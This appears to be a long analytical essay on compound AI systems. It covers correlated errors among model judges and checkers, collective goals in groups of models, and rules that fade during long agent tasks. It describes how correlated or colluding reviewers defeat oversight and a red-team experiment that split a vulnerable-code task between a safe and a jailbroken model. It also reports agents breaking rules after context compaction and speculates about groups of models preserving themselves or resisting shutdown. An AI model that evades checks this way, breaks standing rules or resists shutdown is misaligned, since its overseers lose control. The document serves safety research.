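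In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a set of questions with four options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models.

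Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they had the same developer or the same underlying design. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when both the developer and the design differed. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. A builder who buys a worker from one company and a reviewer from another may therefore get less variety than one would expect from the names.

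AI models' errors also correlate outside exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasts of 568 events, and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprises too, and the paper cites earlier research in which their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

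### Nine judges, two votes

If two checkers overlap too much, a builder might add more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common choice among 100 people.

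To work out what such a panel is worth, Kohli uses a formula from survey research. Suppose *k* votes each have a variance of *σ*², and any two of them have a correlation of *φ* (phi). The variance of their average is

*σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k*

The average of *n* independent votes has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the panel:

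*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/0.391, so even a very large panel would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the nine judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

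Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because people also disagreed about many of the pairs. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the panel slightly worse, at 1.94 votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the set of questions.

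A panel can also let a single objection stop a release, instead of taking a majority vote. It then misses a problem only when every judge is wrong, which happened on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items. The best judge alone was wrong on 282. By this measure, the extra judges removed most of the misses, though fewer than one would be expected if the judges' errors were independent. The extra judges would also have caused many false alarms, because at least one judge was wrong on 710 items.

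*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for panels of three or more judges, builders can't calculate how often the whole panel fails from the correlations between pairs of judges. The table illustrates why with an invented example, listing which of three checkers fail in each of four equally likely situations.

| Situation | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | First only |
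| 2 | First and third | Second only |
| 3 | Second and third | Third only |
| 4 | None | All three |

In both panels, each checker fails half the time and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent checkers would. But the checkers in panel A never all fail together, while those in panel B all fail together a quarter of the time.

Real models look somewhat more like panel B. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Standard statistical models that he fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few of the 17 might also not be real failures, because a faulty answer key would make every model appear wrong. Even so, the result suggests that builders who look only at how often pairs of models fail together will underestimate how often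 all of them do.

### Mixing model families

The usual advice is to choose checkers from different model families. Several of these studies compared how correlated errors are between models from the same family and between models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation in two ways, which the table lists separately.

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
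| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Mixing families lowered the correlation every time, but usually not by much. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs of judges came from two different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which covers rough numerical estimates by small models, finds no clear difference between same-family and mixed-family pairs.

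Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether a lower correlation reduces false agreement, which is what a builder cares about. They gave 15 open-weight models the same true and false claims. They read the models' answers and also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The two kinds of probe in the table differ in how they learn to separate true and false claims.

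With mass-mean probes, mixing families reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With logistic probes, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The effect was small because, according to the formula, only about half of the false agreement came from correlation, and the rest came from how often each model was wrong. Two of the five families also had only one model each. These models were less accurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. When the researchers left them out, logistic probes showed no difference. Mass-mean probes still showed an improvement of about one percentage point, but it was no longer clear among models of similar size.

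False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, ranging from 0.5% to 29% across all pairs and sets of claims. A builder would therefore learn much more by testing a particular worker and reviewer together than by checking who made them.

Such a test normally requires someone to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the set of claims. It can't detect a shared error when two models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because each model's answers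 are consistent.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Shared failures can also begin in training. If the same training method produced both a worker and its reviewer, whatever makes that method fail may affect both. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models behave as intended and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

Three of the techniques need relatively few resources and fit easily into current training. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers they like. In the second, another AI model rates the answers by following written principles. In the third, weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's judgments, and the technique relies on the strong model doing better than its supervisor.

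The other four are debate, Christiano's iterated amplification, representation engineering and Scientist AI. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
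|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong training, debate |
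| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

Dung and Mai couldn't decide whether debate would be too expensive, or whether great capability or collusion would defeat Scientist AI.

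The three techniques that are easy to adopt have almost the same weaknesses, so combining them gives much less protection than their number suggests. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have different weaknesses, but mainly because they depart so far from current practice, which also makes them hard to adopt. Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, and iterated amplification requires people to break down every task.

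Among the less demanding options, debate and representation engineering complement each other best. Debate might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, which representation engineering could miss. Representation engineering doesn't depend on a judge, so it avoids several of debate's problems. Dung and Mai think combining the two would prevent almost all the failures on their list. The exception is that both could fail if good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations, which is also the condition that affects the most techniques.

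This comparison rests on argument rather than experiments, and its authors call it "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries in their table are debatable. For instance, they list iterated amplification as having no problems with deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The comparison also can't be used to find a value for *ρ*, because two techniques that can fail under the same condition may still fail on different occasions.

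### From test questions to rare disasters

Most of these measurements come from questions that have known answers and that models often get wrong. A reviewer in a compound system instead reads another model's work, with that model's explanations attached. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may correlate more in that setting. Kohli says only that the correlation could differ for tasks such as code review. When the reviewer is less capable than the worker, there is a further problem, because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot.

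Most of these studies compare models with other models, whereas the shop's last check is a person. That person may well have different blind spots from the reviewer but sees only the reviewer's report.

Separate checks may be more prone to failing together in rare situations than in ordinary ones. Nogueira and colleagues tested programs separately on typical inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. On average, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on typical inputs, compared with 71.8% on edge cases. Edge cases in programming exercises are not disasters, but the increase is worrying because builders add extra checks largely to catch unusual failures.

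Testing can't easily establish how often a set of checks fails together when such failures are very rare. If a system passes *n* random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To confirm that ten safeguards fail together at most once in ten billion cases, a builder would need about 30 billion tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming independence when software must almost never fail, and that subjective arguments for the assumption aren't strong enough to replace experiments.

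All these studies also measured accidental failures. None of the models had a reason to fail together, so their correlations reflect common training, similar designs and difficult questions. Models that coordinated deliberately could behave quite differently. Suppose a worker and a reviewer would both let through one kind of harmful change, which makes up one in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 ordinary tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no such change, and the two models' errors on the other tasks could look unrelated. Investigators who need AI to help them examine a failure may face the same problem, as they did after the July 2026 incident, when they had to rely on a model that was itself implicated.

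## Can a group of models pursue a goal that none of them was given?

Checkers that share a blind spot can miss the same fault without sharing an aim. But a group of models might also cause the same kind of harm repeatedly because the group, in effect, pursues a goal. A group is goal-directed in the same sense as a single model if assuming it has a goal helps us predict what it does. This definition doesn't explain where the group's goal would come from.

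### Three sources of a collective aim

Suppose the online shop's coding system becomes very good at producing changes that its reviewer doesn't object to, whether or not they are good changes. Nobody asked for this, and it could have happened in three ways.

All the models may share the aim. If the five components run on one model, and training taught that model to get its work accepted, each component will try to do so in its own role.

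Or perhaps only the orchestrator has the aim. It tells the workers to leave out anything the reviewer tends to question, and they follow their instructions.

The aim may also come from the way the system combines its components' outputs. Suppose each worker writes ten drafts, the reviewer looks for faults, and an ordinary script releases the first draft that gets no objection. The workers aren't trying to avoid objections. But if the shop switches to a reviewer that objects to long drafts, the released drafts get shorter, even though the workers write exactly as before. We can predict the system well by assuming that it aims to release whatever the reviewer accepts, but none of its components has that aim.

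| Source of the aim | Who has it | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | Every member | Replacing the members with models that lack it |
| Orchestrator's aim | The orchestrator | Replacing the orchestrator |
| Combination | No member | Changing how the system combines outputs |

A group can pursue a shared aim without a leader. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of Nicolas Bourbaki, the name under which a group of mathematicians published from the mid-1930s. They set out to formulate modern mathematics rigorously and abstractly, criticised every draft together, and relied on a shared ideal of mathematics to keep the group going. This may be easier for AI models than for people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that a group of agents may all be copies of one model, which reduces conflict between their aims.

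*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers used two models to write computer code with security holes. They gave the difficult but harmless parts of the task to Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the harmful parts to a weaker model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The aim came from the people who split up the task, and an orchestrator with a harmful aim could split it up in the same way.

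Only an aim that comes from combination is one that no member has. It is also the hardest to find by testing components separately.

### A release that most of the models oppose

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit study when a group counts as an agent in its own right, a topic called group agency. One of their central examples is the discursive dilemma, in which a group reaches different conclusions from the same opinions depending on how it combines them.

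Suppose three models vote on whether the shop should release a change. The shop's policy is to release a change only if its tests pass and it touches no user data.

| | Tests pass | No user data is touched | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model applies the policy correctly to its own beliefs. If the system counts the votes on release, it blocks the change by two to one. If it counts the votes on each condition and then applies the policy, both conditions pass by two to one, and it releases the change. So whoever wrote the counting script decided the outcome, perhaps without noticing there was a choice.

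Each model can hold one of four combinations of views on the two conditions, so three models have 4³ = 64 possible sets of views. The two ways of counting give different results in six of them. Real votes won't be spread evenly over the 64, but the conflict doesn't require unusual votes.

Counting the votes on each condition separately is riskier here. Model 2 votes that the change touches user data, and Model 3 votes that the tests fail. If either is right, the shop shouldn't release the change, but the other models outvote each objection.

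List and Pettit concluded that a group can't always follow the majority on every question and keep its judgments consistent. It must sometimes accept a conclusion that most of its members reject. This is part of their case for treating some groups as agents distinct from their members.

The dilemma shows that a rule for combining votes can lead a group to do something its members don't favour, but it doesn't show that the rule gives the group a goal. If the system had the goal of releasing changes, we would expect it to keep working towards a release when something got in the way, for example by rewriting the change to satisfy Model 2 or asking for a new vote. The counting script does neither. If one more model votes "no" on either condition, the script blocks the change and stops.

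### Two programs with a goal that neither has

Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, come closer. One program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring.

Suppose the shop uses such a pair to choose a banner for its home page. The critic predicts the sales from each banner, and its score depends only on the accuracy of its predictions. The actor's score depends only on the critic's prediction for the banner it chooses. Neither program's score depends directly on sales, but together they settle on the banner that brings in the most sales, as long as the actor tries each one occasionally. If customers' tastes change, the critic corrects its predictions and the actor switches banners.

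*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains formally why we can treat this pair as one agent that maximises reward. It compares a detailed model of the two programs with a simpler one that contains a single decision-maker. The simpler model is valid if it still predicts correctly when someone changes how part of the system works.

Their definition of an agent has two conditions. The agent's behaviour must be the best response for some utility function in every context, where a context includes the rules that the other parts follow. The agent must also behave differently in at least two contexts. Without the second condition, anything would count as an agent, because even a stone maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value.

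We can use the requirement about contexts to distinguish the pair's goal from the actor's. Suppose the shop freezes the critic while its predictions are wrong. The actor will keep choosing the banner with the highest predicted sales, even as real sales fall. So the actor's own goal is high predicted sales, and the pair pursues real sales only while the critic can still correct its predictions.

This is a clear case of a goal that comes from combining parts. But engineers designed the pair to maximise reward, so it shows that such goals are possible without showing that they are likely to arise unintended in a team of language models.

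Jørgensen and colleagues also use their method to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into one agent. The result can depend on which standard of rational choice we assume. In one of their examples, a group doesn't count as a collective agent if each member simply makes its best response to the others, but does under another standard.

### Tendencies without a will

Drexler described a much looser group, an economy of AI services. He argued that it would tend towards the subgoals people fear in a single powerful agent, without anyone planning this.

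The tendencies come from ordinary local incentives. Services that are useful and don't disrupt their own operation are less likely to be scrapped, so lasting services accumulate in the economy. Customers pay for security that protects software from tampering, which preserves the software's existing purposes. Competition improves the technology, including AI. Services acquire resources by doing paid work, or by theft and fraud. Drexler notes that companies and other parts of today's global economy already pursue all of these things.

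He compares calling this a will to saying that an ecosystem has a will. Talking about an ecosystem that way may be useful, but it doesn't make an ecosystem the same kind of thing as an agent with a plan. He also rejects the argument that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue these subgoals better, because a system that did so for that reason would already have to be an agent.

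Drexler is right that the argument is circular, but a group could become more like an agent in other ways. People could add an orchestrator, or competition could favour groups that coordinate well. By the plain definition, an economy is already somewhat goal-directed. For example, if one supplier closes, buyers find another, and we can predict this without knowing who the buyers will be.

Whether the system can plan around its overseers matters more for safety. Competition can make a service very hard to remove, because thousands of businesses depend on it. But competition alone can't lead the economy to hide its intentions before an inspection, because some part of the system would have to foresee the inspection. An orchestrator, or members that share an aim, could do that.

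Drexler considered the question open. He saw no clear boundary between agents and other systems, so he called for two kinds of research on avoiding unintended agent-like behaviour. One would study how to design stable and transparent systems, and the other would use theories of agents to work out what dangerous combinations would look like.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes the abilities a group can gain from the goals it can gain, using termites as an example. A colony can build a mound that no termite could build alone. Assuming that the colony wants to build a mound predicts its behaviour very well, but assuming the same of a single termite may not help predict what it does.

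In the report's AI example, a large social network uses many moderation bots. Some are programmed to increase the time users spend on the site, and others to remove content users dislike. Together they could gradually shift the political views of the whole population, although none is programmed to do so.

This shift in users' views would be serious, but it may be a side effect rather than a goal. If users' views moved back for some unrelated reason and the bots pushed them in the same direction again, the system would in effect be steering opinion. If the bots instead followed whatever then held people's attention, the system would only be pursuing attention.

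Hammond and colleagues suggest a more direct way for a collective goal to arise. Agents might come to rely on each other to finish their work, so that keeping the group running helps with every task. The group would then have a reason to preserve itself, even if no member tried to preserve itself when acting alone. They acknowledge that this is speculative. When their report appeared in February 2025, they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI systems, though simple robots modelled on termites had built large structures without central control. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI has since provided a real case of collective action.

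### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They define AGI as AI that can do any task people routinely do.

In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses them. The first agent then combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

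The argument is partly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies have a reason to buy cheaper specialists and send each task to the most suitable one. Shared standards for communication between agents make this easier. The group's abilities might grow gradually as new specialists join, or suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that makes much better use of the existing ones. The group may not need an orchestrator if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack.

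People could be part of the patchwork too. The AI agents might hire them for narrow expert tasks or physical work while keeping control of the overall objectives.

A patchwork might have no clear starting point. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve many kinds of problem that no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They also propose safeguards based on controlled markets for agents.

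The hypothesis depends on specialists remaining cheaper or better than one general model, and it mainly concerns ability. A group that can do any task may not pursue anything between tasks. Tomašev and colleagues, citing List and Pettit, say that group agents may have motivations different from their members', but the financial report doesn't illustrate this, because the first agent already has the goal of producing the report and uses the others to achieve it.

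For now, the patchwork hypothesis gives more reason to worry about an orchestrator's goal than about a goal that arises from combining models. A harmful orchestrator would be much more dangerous if it could use a wide range of capable specialists.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Researchers need a measurement, not just an impression, to test whether a group has a collective goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the plain definition into a number. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

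In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Scoring the mouse for the goal of getting cheese takes three steps.

1. For each possible success rate, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from a mouse that always fails to one that always succeeds.
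2. They choose the prediction that best fits what the mouse does.
3. They measure how much better that prediction is than a coin toss.

The score is

MEG = maximum over *q* of the average of Σ[log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". *q*(*d* | *s*) is the predicted probability that the system chooses *d* when it observes *s*. Each choice has *n* options, and the sum Σ covers all the system's choices. The average is over what the system really does.

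The mouse makes one choice between two options, and the best prediction is that it finds the cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, while a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from its effect on the outcome.

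A program can score high only if its goal would be hard to reach by accident. When the target area in a small grid world was lengthened from one square to four, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 for a program that always chose the best route. More routes led to the larger target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

The score depends heavily on which goal researchers test. If they don't think of the right outcome, a strongly goal-directed system can get a low score. If they count a system's own actions as its goal, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model for the text it produces would not be very insightful. The method also requires researchers to try different behaviours in the system's environment, so they can't calculate the score from the system's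 records alone.

### Does the measure work for groups?

The formula adds up a set of decisions, which don't all have to come from one model. We could include every decision by the shop's five models and test whether they pursue accepted changes as a group. However, MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss groups, and using the formula this way raises two problems.

First, more decisions allow a higher score. A model that makes one choice between two options can score up to 0.693, and five such models together can score up to 5 × 0.693 ≈ 3.47. A group could therefore outscore each of its members without being any more goal-directed. Researchers would have to compare each score with its maximum.

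Second, we can't tell from the score where the goal comes from. Suppose the five models work together perfectly, and only one combination of behaviours gets the best result. Each model's behaviour is then the best available given what the others do, so every model gets the maximum score if we score them one at a time and treat the others as part of the environment. The actor in the banner example would appear to pursue sales, although it pursues the critic's predictions. To find the source of the goal, researchers have to change some parts and see what the rest do, as Jørgensen and colleagues' definition requires.

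*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a more basic difficulty by adding a second mouse. Both mice can smell the cheese and watch each other, and they move at the same time. If they compete, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, we have to consider what each mouse expects the other to expect, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

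They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system, and another researcher could choose a different model. Jørgensen and colleagues' method addresses part of the objection, because it allows the rules that agents follow to depend on each other in a loop. But it doesn't make goal-directedness easy to calculate for large groups.

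I would not conclude from this that such measures are useless.

 Two researchers who state their models openly can at least check which one predicts the group's next actions better.

Looking inside the models could also help. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give two reasons not to rely on behaviour alone. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well when that serves its purpose. They had a language model navigate simple mazes and could partly decode its position, the target's location and its planned moves from its internal activity.

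Their behavioural tests also showed how easily a goal can be misread. When a maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer might have thought that collecting keys was its goal. A group of models has no single set of internal activity to examine, and a goal that arises from their combination may not appear inside any member.

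### Ten models guess a number

Another approach is to measure whether a group works as a unit, without first guessing its goal. Riedl (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using groups of ten language models, mainly GPT-4.1.

Each group of ten models had to match a hidden target number. In every round, each model proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded if the proposals added up to the target. The models couldn't communicate, see each other's guesses or find out how many others were playing. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

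Models that all behave alike do badly at this. If the target is 53 and all ten propose 6, the total is 60. If they all then propose 5, it is 50. Identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can reach 53 only if some members behave differently.

Riedl compared three conditions. In the first, groups received only the rules. In the second, each model also received a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the third, the models received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

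He looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a light comes on if the results differ. All of the information about the light is synergistic, because knowing one result doesn't help us predict whether it is on, but knowing both lets us work it out exactly.

One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group as a whole predicts its own future with how well its members do:

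*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, its total minus the target. *X*ₖ,ₜ is the difference between member *k*'s guess and an equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the sum covers all ten members. A positive *S* means the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the members' separate contributions do when added together. The test can miss synergy when members duplicate each other, because the sum then counts the same information several times.

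Riedl used other tests for pairs and groups of three, and compared the results with scrambled data to rule out coincidence. He found signs of synergy in all three conditions. With only the rules, however, the members showed little useful coordination. Personas gave members stable differences, so that some consistently guessed lower than others. Only the groups with the extra instruction had both stable differences and contributions that complemented each other in pursuit of the target.

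Synergy and duplicated information together predicted success, but neither did alone. The members had to be similar enough to work towards the same result and different enough to fill different roles.

This is good evidence that a few words in the instructions can turn a collection of models into a coordinated group. It isn't evidence of a new goal, because Riedl had told every member to match the number, and the group only developed a way to do it.

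### What a claim of emergence has to show

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026), Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the relevant outcome that they don't carry separately. A team that outperforms each of its members doesn't automatically meet this general standard, because it may be benefiting from more attempts or from one very good member.

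The standard requires classifying all the information as unique to one part, duplicated or synergistic. The number of categories grows so quickly with the number of parts that a complete calculation is impractical for six or more, so Riedl tested pairs and triplets in his groups of ten. Researchers also disagree about how to define duplicated information, and no definition can have all the properties they want.

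Meeting the standard would not show that the group has a goal. The light that compares two coin tosses has perfect synergy but no goal. Researchers would also need evidence that the group adjusts its behaviour to reach the same outcome when conditions change.

A group that shows no synergy could still be dangerous. Riedl and Rosas note that parts which behave identically can provide only duplicated information. Ten copies of a model that all try to avoid shutdown in the same way might therefore show no synergy, even though they share an aim. Duplication also makes a group robust, since the other copies carry on if one fails. Measures of synergy are better suited to finding new forms of coordination than to finding a bad aim that every member acquired in training.

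### When roles appear suddenly

A group's organisation can also change quickly without anyone giving it a new goal. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models this mathematically, with many agents that repeatedly meet in pairs and each choose whether to go first or defer.

| | The other goes | The other defers |
|---|---|---|
| You go | −1 each | You get 6, the other gets 2 |
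| You defer | You get 2, the other gets 6 | 3 each |

If the agents have no way to coordinate, their best equilibrium is to choose at random, which earns each of them 2.5 on average. If they reliably take opposite roles, each averages 4.

Each agent carries a summary of its past choices, which others can read imperfectly. When two agents meet, the one with the stronger record of going first goes first, and the other defers. Their choices strengthen their records, which makes the same roles more likely next time. This feedback works like a microphone near a loudspeaker, where the sound grows into a squeal if each trip round the loop makes it louder and dies away if each trip makes it quieter.

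The strength of this feedback is the product of four factors:

loop gain = persistence of records × agents' cognitive capacity × clarity of the signal × strength of the social rules

Below a gain of 1, small differences between the agents fade. Above 1, they grow, and the population splits into leaders and followers. If the gain is 0.9, a 12% improvement in any one factor raises it past 1, to about 1.01. This can happen without the agents becoming more capable. For example, a company that runs a platform for agents could cause it by making the agents' histories easier to read.

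When a network of agents faces many kinds of situation, its members can develop separate roles for each kind. If the rules for these situations differ widely in strength, the roles appear one after another as the gain rises, which gives an observer time to notice. The roles can appear almost at once if many of the rules are about equally strong. Puelma Touzel connects this to the patchwork hypothesis, since a network of limited agents might abruptly gain new abilities when its members begin to specialise.

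The model is a theory with simulations, not an experiment on language models. It also explains how roles appear, rather than goals. The agents start with an interest in their own payoffs, and under the rules of the game, cooperation raises those payoffs. The model gives the population no further aim.

The shop's five models already have fixed roles, so they are unlikely to reorganise in this way. The theory is more relevant to large groups whose members meet repeatedly and can see what others have done, as OpenAI's agents could on their message board in July 2026. In such a group, one member's harmful aim could spread much further once the others learn to follow.

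## How do a compound system's aims shift over time?

A compound system's aims can change while its members and their roles stay the same. In the online shop's coding system, this could happen within one long task, as components lose their instructions or pick up habits from earlier work. The aims could also change over months, as the shop buys new models and rearranges the old ones. Experiments cover changes within a task fairly well. The debate about the slower changes began years before today's systems existed, and we can now check some of its predictions.

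### Rules that fade during a task

Suppose the shop's owner tells the orchestrator, at the start of a 50-step task, never to edit the payment page. If each step has a 98% chance of preserving the rule, the chance that it survives to the end is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the software restates the rule every ten steps, the chance that it survives any one stretch is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Restating the rule makes each lapse end sooner. On average, the orchestrator works without the rule for about 19 of the 50 steps if nobody restates it, and for about 5 if the software restates it every ten steps. The chance of completing all five ten-step stretches without a lapse is still 36%, or (0.98¹⁰)⁵.

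The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, that the risks are independent, that a lost rule never comes back by itself, and that restating it always works. The orchestrator may also lose the rule without breaking it, since it may have no reason to touch the payment page.

A rule often disappears all at once. When a model's history grows too long, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary, in a step called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) tested how compaction affects standing rules. Seven models each received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did a long stretch of harmless work, and then got a request that would break the rule. No model broke it with the full history available, but after a single compaction they broke it 30% of the time.

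The difference came from summaries that dropped the rule. For 81 of the cases with compaction, a panel of other models judged whether the summary had kept the rule. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 cases where the summary had kept it, but they broke it in 40% of the other 63. Making the history longer without summarising it had no such effect on the one model Chen tested this way.

Compaction mostly weakened an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a company's live database. A model's training gives it some reason to protect the database, but it can learn only from the text in front of it that a shop never spends more than $100 without asking.

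In a compound system, one component may summarise the history for another. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek's model. Its good behaviour depended on how it wrote summaries, so a builder who tested it alone would have learned little about how it would behave with DeepSeek's summaries.

How often summaries drop rules depends heavily on the setting. In 44 real working sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries kept about 81% of users' constraints. Those summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. On one test suite cited in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), summaries kept only 17% of constraints. Shorter summaries also keep fewer rules. When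 Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share kept fell from 88% to 23%.

Chen fixed the problem by having the software copy the rule back in, word for word, after every compaction. This took only about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Many frameworks don't compact the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and rules placed there survived without being copied back in.

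### Copying earlier behaviour

An instruction can lose its influence on a language model even while it remains in the model's context, because the model tends to continue the pattern of the preceding text. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated investment fund. A model managed the fund's shares with one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. Emails and news articles pushed it towards another, such as making more profit, without directly telling it to change its goal.

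Their main drift score compares two runs:

drift = share of the budget invested in line with the goal in a normal run − the same share under pressure

If a model normally puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares but only 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. A firmer instruction to pursue the assigned goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

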